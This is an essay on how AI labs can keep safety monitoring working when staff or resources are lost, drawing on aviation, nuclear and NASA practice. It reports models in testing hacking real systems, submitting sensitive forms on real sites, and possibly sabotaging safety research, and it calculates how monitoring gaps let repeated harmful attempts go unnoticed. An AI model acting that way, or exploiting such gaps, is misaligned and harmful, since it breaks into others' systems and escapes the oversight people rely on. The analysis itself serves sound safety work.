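A model that passes every check causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved sites run by US government agencies, but all had minimal real-world impact. AISI found in May that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, but warned that the properties these methods rely on may not last and that some of the loss could go unnoticed.

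Anthropic also argues that a model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch at least one of them in time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a harmful plan takes five attempts, that monitors cover 90% of the model's work, and that they detect 70% of the harmful acts they cover. Each attempt then has a 63% chance of detection. If the attempts are independent, all five go unnoticed with probability 0.37⁵, or 0.7%. If strain reduces coverage to 60% and detection to 40%, that probability rises to 0.76⁵, about 25%. The argument is sound for a lab with working monitors, but the invented lab had let its monitoring decline. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe if a model had an unnoticed misalignment that affected its behavior in general.

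Some harm would also be hard to recognize as harm. The threat Anthropic describes in its April report includes a model altering the results of AI safety research. This might hurt nobody at the time, but it would leave a latent condition in the lab's defenses against later, probably more capable models.

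## What keeps defenses working when an organization is under strain?

Defenses last longer under strain if an organization sets rules in advance for what it will stop doing when a safeguard is missing, and if the people who can waive those rules are not responsible for output. Airlines, nuclear plants and NASA have all adopted versions of this idea. Each version has failed somewhere, either because people followed the rule but missed its purpose or because someone with the power to grant an exemption wanted one.

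### Flying with broken parts

Airliners regularly take off with something broken. For each type of plane, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on a master minimum equipment list. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter but not looser. An entry gives the number of items that must work, any precautions for the crew and mechanics, and a repair deadline, which under US rules is often three, ten or 120 days. For example, some airliners may fly with one of their two air-conditioning units broken if they stay at a lower altitude. Because these limits are set in advance, a pilot who finds a fault at the gate doesn't have to argue about safety with a dispatcher who wants the plane to leave.

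The evidence that these lists prevent accidents is indirect, because all large airlines use them, so there is no comparison group. They do limit how long a degraded mode can last. At Bhopal, the refrigeration stayed off for six months, with no deadline for turning it back on.

A list can also make it seem safe to keep operating when the cause of a fault is still unknown. On August 20, 2008, mechanics in Madrid found that the heater of a temperature probe on a Spanair plane was running on the ground, when it should have been off. The list allowed the plane to fly without the heater because no ice was forecast, so they disconnected it without finding out why it was on. The crew then forgot to extend the flaps, the alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 of the 172 people on board died. One relay served both the heater and the alarm, so the heater fault may have been a sign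 that the alarm would fail, although Spanish investigators could not prove it.

### Nuclear limits with a deadline

American nuclear plants operate under similar limits, which are part of their licenses. If one emergency diesel generator breaks down, a plant typically has 72 hours to repair it, though some have up to 14 days. If the repair takes longer, operators have six hours to shut the reactor down and 36 hours to cool it. If a plant is outside its limits and the license doesn't specify a response, operators must start preparing to shut down within an hour.

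The deadline limits the added risk, which is roughly the increase in the accident rate multiplied by the time the safeguard is out. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a generator raises the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. Three days without it would add a risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, and a full year would add about 1 in 11,000. The limit is weaker if the generator keeps failing, because each breakdown starts a new 72-hour deadline.

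US regulations also set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift. If someone is unexpectedly absent, a plant can typically run below the minimum for up to two hours, provided managers start looking for a replacement immediately.

These limits do stop profitable plants. In August 2012 the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut shut down Unit 2 for almost two weeks because the sea water that cooled the reactor had risen above its limit of 75°F (24°C). Two years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a limit of 80°F. The owner had to justify the new limit with an engineering analysis, which distinguishes this change from the unexamined drift that Cook and Rasmussen describe.

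The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came much closer to disaster. Under its operating limits, the plant could not run with any leak through the metal that contains the reactor's pressure, but nobody had looked closely enough to find one. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by December 31. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare the owner financial harm.

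### Staff cuts as a safety change

Britain treats reorganizations and layoffs at nuclear sites much like changes to the equipment. Condition 36 of each site's license requires the company to keep adequate money and staff. The company must also assess any change in its structure or resources that may affect safety before making the change. Companies keep a list of the posts and skills a site needs, and grade each proposed change by the harm it could do if planned badly. The regulator can require companies to get its agreement before they make a change. The condition followed inspections in the late 1990s, including one at Dounreay in Scotland, where reorganization had left the operator short of expertise and dependent on contractors.

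It is hard to show that the condition has prevented accidents, because when a manager drops a dangerous proposal, nobody can count the accident it would have caused. The argument for the condition is that staff cuts are easier to stop than to reverse, since experienced people take other jobs instead of waiting to be rehired.

The Chemical Safety Board found that before the Texas City explosion, BP had not effectively assessed how changes to its staff and organization would affect safety, including the cut from two control room operators to one. Even a company that assesses every change can miss the total effect of ten small cuts if it judges them one at a time. Each cut may seem acceptable compared with the previous month's staffing, so managers need to compare the current staff with the original list of posts.

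### Reporting without punishment

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots did not trust the FAA with reports it could use to punish them, so NASA has run the system since 1976. NASA staff remove names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

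Protection from punishment can greatly increase reporting. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected people who reported, its air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in a year, compared with about 15 the year before. This is good evidence that fear had kept people from reporting problems, but it does not show that accidents fell. Someone also has to act on the reports. Pilots had reported close calls near Washington's airport for years before the 2025 collision, but the FAA did not move the helicopter route.

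AI labs have internal reporting channels. At Anthropic, staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and can send the report to someone other than the officer who runs the policy. But an internal channel would not have helped TWA. In 2026 three AI labs disclosed that models they were testing had hacked real systems, so an early warning from one lab might have helped the others.

### An engineer who can refuse

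The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request.

The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be in charge of the shuttle's technical requirements and who alone could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the group directly, and the group would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Much of the shuttle's safety staff had until then depended on the shuttle program for funding, so the program had influence over the people who checked its requests for waivers.

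In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, who held the new authority, and its head of safety formally opposed launching Discovery until engineers had redesigned more of the foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely. Unlike the requests for images in 2003, the two officials' objection reached the administrator, and he had to defend his decision publicly.

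The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. This record is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss is

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68

or about two in three, even if nothing had improved.

### What AI labs have promised to stop

David Robinson's call for nuclear-style safety at AI labs would presumably include limits of this kind. However, AI labs' safety frameworks mostly start from what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development when a company's safeguards are insufficient for the risk. If half of a monitoring team resigns, the model is no more capable, but someone has to judge whether the remaining safeguards are still sufficient, which is the kind of judgment a minimum equipment list is meant to avoid.

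The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has no clause on what must stop when safety staff, monitoring or outside review falls below a set level. In the nearest clause, Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as described in its Risk Reports or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so a team could shrink and recover before the public heard of it. A designated officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't quantify what is sufficient.

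Anthropic's promises to delay development depend on its competitors. For models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it promises a delay if it is clearly ahead or if all its rivals at that level can make a strong case that their own models are safe. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Earlier versions of the policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, went further. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

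Anthropic also considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. It is reasonable to object to specifying in 2026 what a 2028 model will need, but setting a minimum for the current monitoring team would not require a forecast.

Fixed limits are also easy to revise. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That explanation may be right, but the change resembles the creep in limits that Cook and Rasmussen expect.

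OpenAI has come closer to a nuclear-style limit, at least for software. Its August 2026 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, makes monitoring a condition for training and testing its most capable models with tools. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is also designed to stop the models' output if the system itself fails.

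This default covers equipment, but a monitoring team can fail while its software is working. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response. These layers should reduce the number of alerts people read, but someone still has to decide within 30 minutes whether a very serious alert is false. The August announcement sets no minimum number of people for that job.

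A required safeguard also protects against misjudging the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated it. If staff turn monitoring on only for models they consider dangerous, a model they underestimate will run unmonitored, and they will have no reason to check.

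A limit on staffing could fit into OpenAI's other documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to a model's abilities. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks. The justification includes "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which it "may no longer hold", and losing half the monitoring team could be one of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing its framework for these documents.

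Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also organized around capability. It centers on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, addresses resources more directly. It asks signatories to give the people responsible for managing risk appropriate resources, including staff and computing power. METR's (2025) template for companies that follow the code has a heading for this. But a lab that has just lost half its reviewers can argue that the four who remain are an appropriate number.

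California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. A lab that wrote a minimum number of reviewers into its framework would therefore be legally required to meet that minimum. It could still change the framework, but it would have to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

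### Finding the losses that matter

A lab that wants to write such a limit has to know which losses are dangerous. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed, looks for accidents in which every part works but people or software give the wrong instruction, often because they lack information. Analysts first list the harms they want to prevent. They then map who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. For every instruction on the map, they ask how it could cause harm, and then why someone might give it in that way.

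Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a hypothetical AI agent that helps researchers inside a company and might leak its code. One instruction on the map is the safety team's order to shut the agent down. The order could cause harm in four ways:

- The team does not give it although code is leaking.
- The team gives it although nothing has leaked.
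- The team gives it too late.
- The team keeps the agent off for too long after the investigation is over.

The third case could easily happen at the invented lab from the earlier sections. The team might be late because the alert was in a backlog, nobody was on duty at night, or the person who saw it had no authority to act. Checking each component separately would miss all of these problems, since the monitor, the reviewers and the off switch all work. The control map would show that the order to stop depends on feedback passing through a small group of tired people.

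Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but the engineers already knew about those incidents, so the result is partly hindsight. Mylius's own analysis is a demonstration on paper that follows one hazard out of 18 and leaves out pre-deployment testing. It shows that the method can produce useful questions about an AI lab, but not that a lab using it would have fewer accidents. A lab would also have to do the analysis before a shock, because it wouldn't have five months afterward.

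### A rule for a lab that loses half its monitoring team

Before its cyberattack, the invented lab received 100 alerts a week, and its eight reviewers could check 120. If four reviewers leave, the remaining four can check 60. If alerts kept arriving at the same rate, 40 would go unread each week, for a total of 160 after four weeks.

To keep the same proportion of spare time, the lab would have to cut alerts to 50 a week. If alerts are proportional to the work the models do, that means halving the work, much as the FAA cut flights in 1981.

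Halving the work would not solve the problem of night shifts. Four reviewers working 40 hours each cover only 160 of the 168 hours in a week, even if nobody is sick, so they could not keep someone on duty at all times as eight could. The rule therefore needs a separate limit on the hours during which risky work can run. If that limit were 16 hours a day, keeping one reviewer on duty would take 112 hours a week, leaving the four reviewers 48 hours for leave, handovers and difficult cases.

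A written rule might look like this:

| When | What the lab must do |
|---|---|
| The day the team falls below six reviewers | Tell every team what is missing, and start no new training run or test with reduced safeguards |
| Within 3 days | Cut the models' work in line with the remaining reviewers, and run risky work only while a reviewer who can stop it is on duty |
| After 30 days, if there are still fewer than six | Pause all risky work and postpone new releases |
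| Before returning to normal | Have the new team catch an agreed share of planted alarms |

The threshold of six is a judgment. With six, the lab can lose two people without stopping anything, and managers get a warning before the number falls to four. Copies of the lab's own model should not count toward the six, because they may miss the same things as the model they are monitoring.

### What the rule would cost

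Suppose the lab needs eight weeks to rebuild the team. In the first month, the models run at half their usual rate, so the lab loses about two weeks of work. In the second, risky work stops, and the lab loses up to four more weeks. If this happens once every two years, the rule reduces the models' work by at most six weeks in 104, or about 6%. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

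The lab could avoid most of this delay by training a few engineers from other teams as reserve reviewers. Because losing a reserve reviewer could delay a release under the rule, even a manager who thinks only about output has a reason to keep this safety margin, which would normally look like waste.

A stronger objection is that a lab could lose its lead because of a six-week delay. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones. The objection is persuasive against an open-ended pause by one lab, but it is weaker against this rule because the lab can shorten the slowdown by hiring. A regulator could remove much of the competitive disadvantage by imposing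 the same minimum on every large lab.

Managers would also find ways around the rule. They might count a trainee as a reviewer, or make the monitors less sensitive so that fewer alerts arrive. The planted alarms are a partial check on both, if someone outside the product teams chooses them.

Exemptions are harder to prevent because some are justified. The NRC sometimes lets a nuclear plant exceed a limit for a short time when a sudden shutdown would be more dangerous than continuing, and it publishes its reasons. A lab might similarly need an exemption so that its models can finish repairing a security flaw. Each exemption could expire after seven days and require a signature from someone who, like NASA's technical authority, isn't responsible for the schedule. The lab could also tell its board every week how many exemptions are in force, since each of the 12 at the invented lab seemed sensible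 on its own.

If the rule were part of the lab's published framework, California could fine the lab for breaking it. But a $1 million fine is less than a large lab would lose by leaving its computers idle for a week, so the fine alone would not deter a manager in a hurry. Whether the lab followed the rule the first time it became expensive would depend mostly on whether the person asked to sign an exemption could refuse without losing their job.
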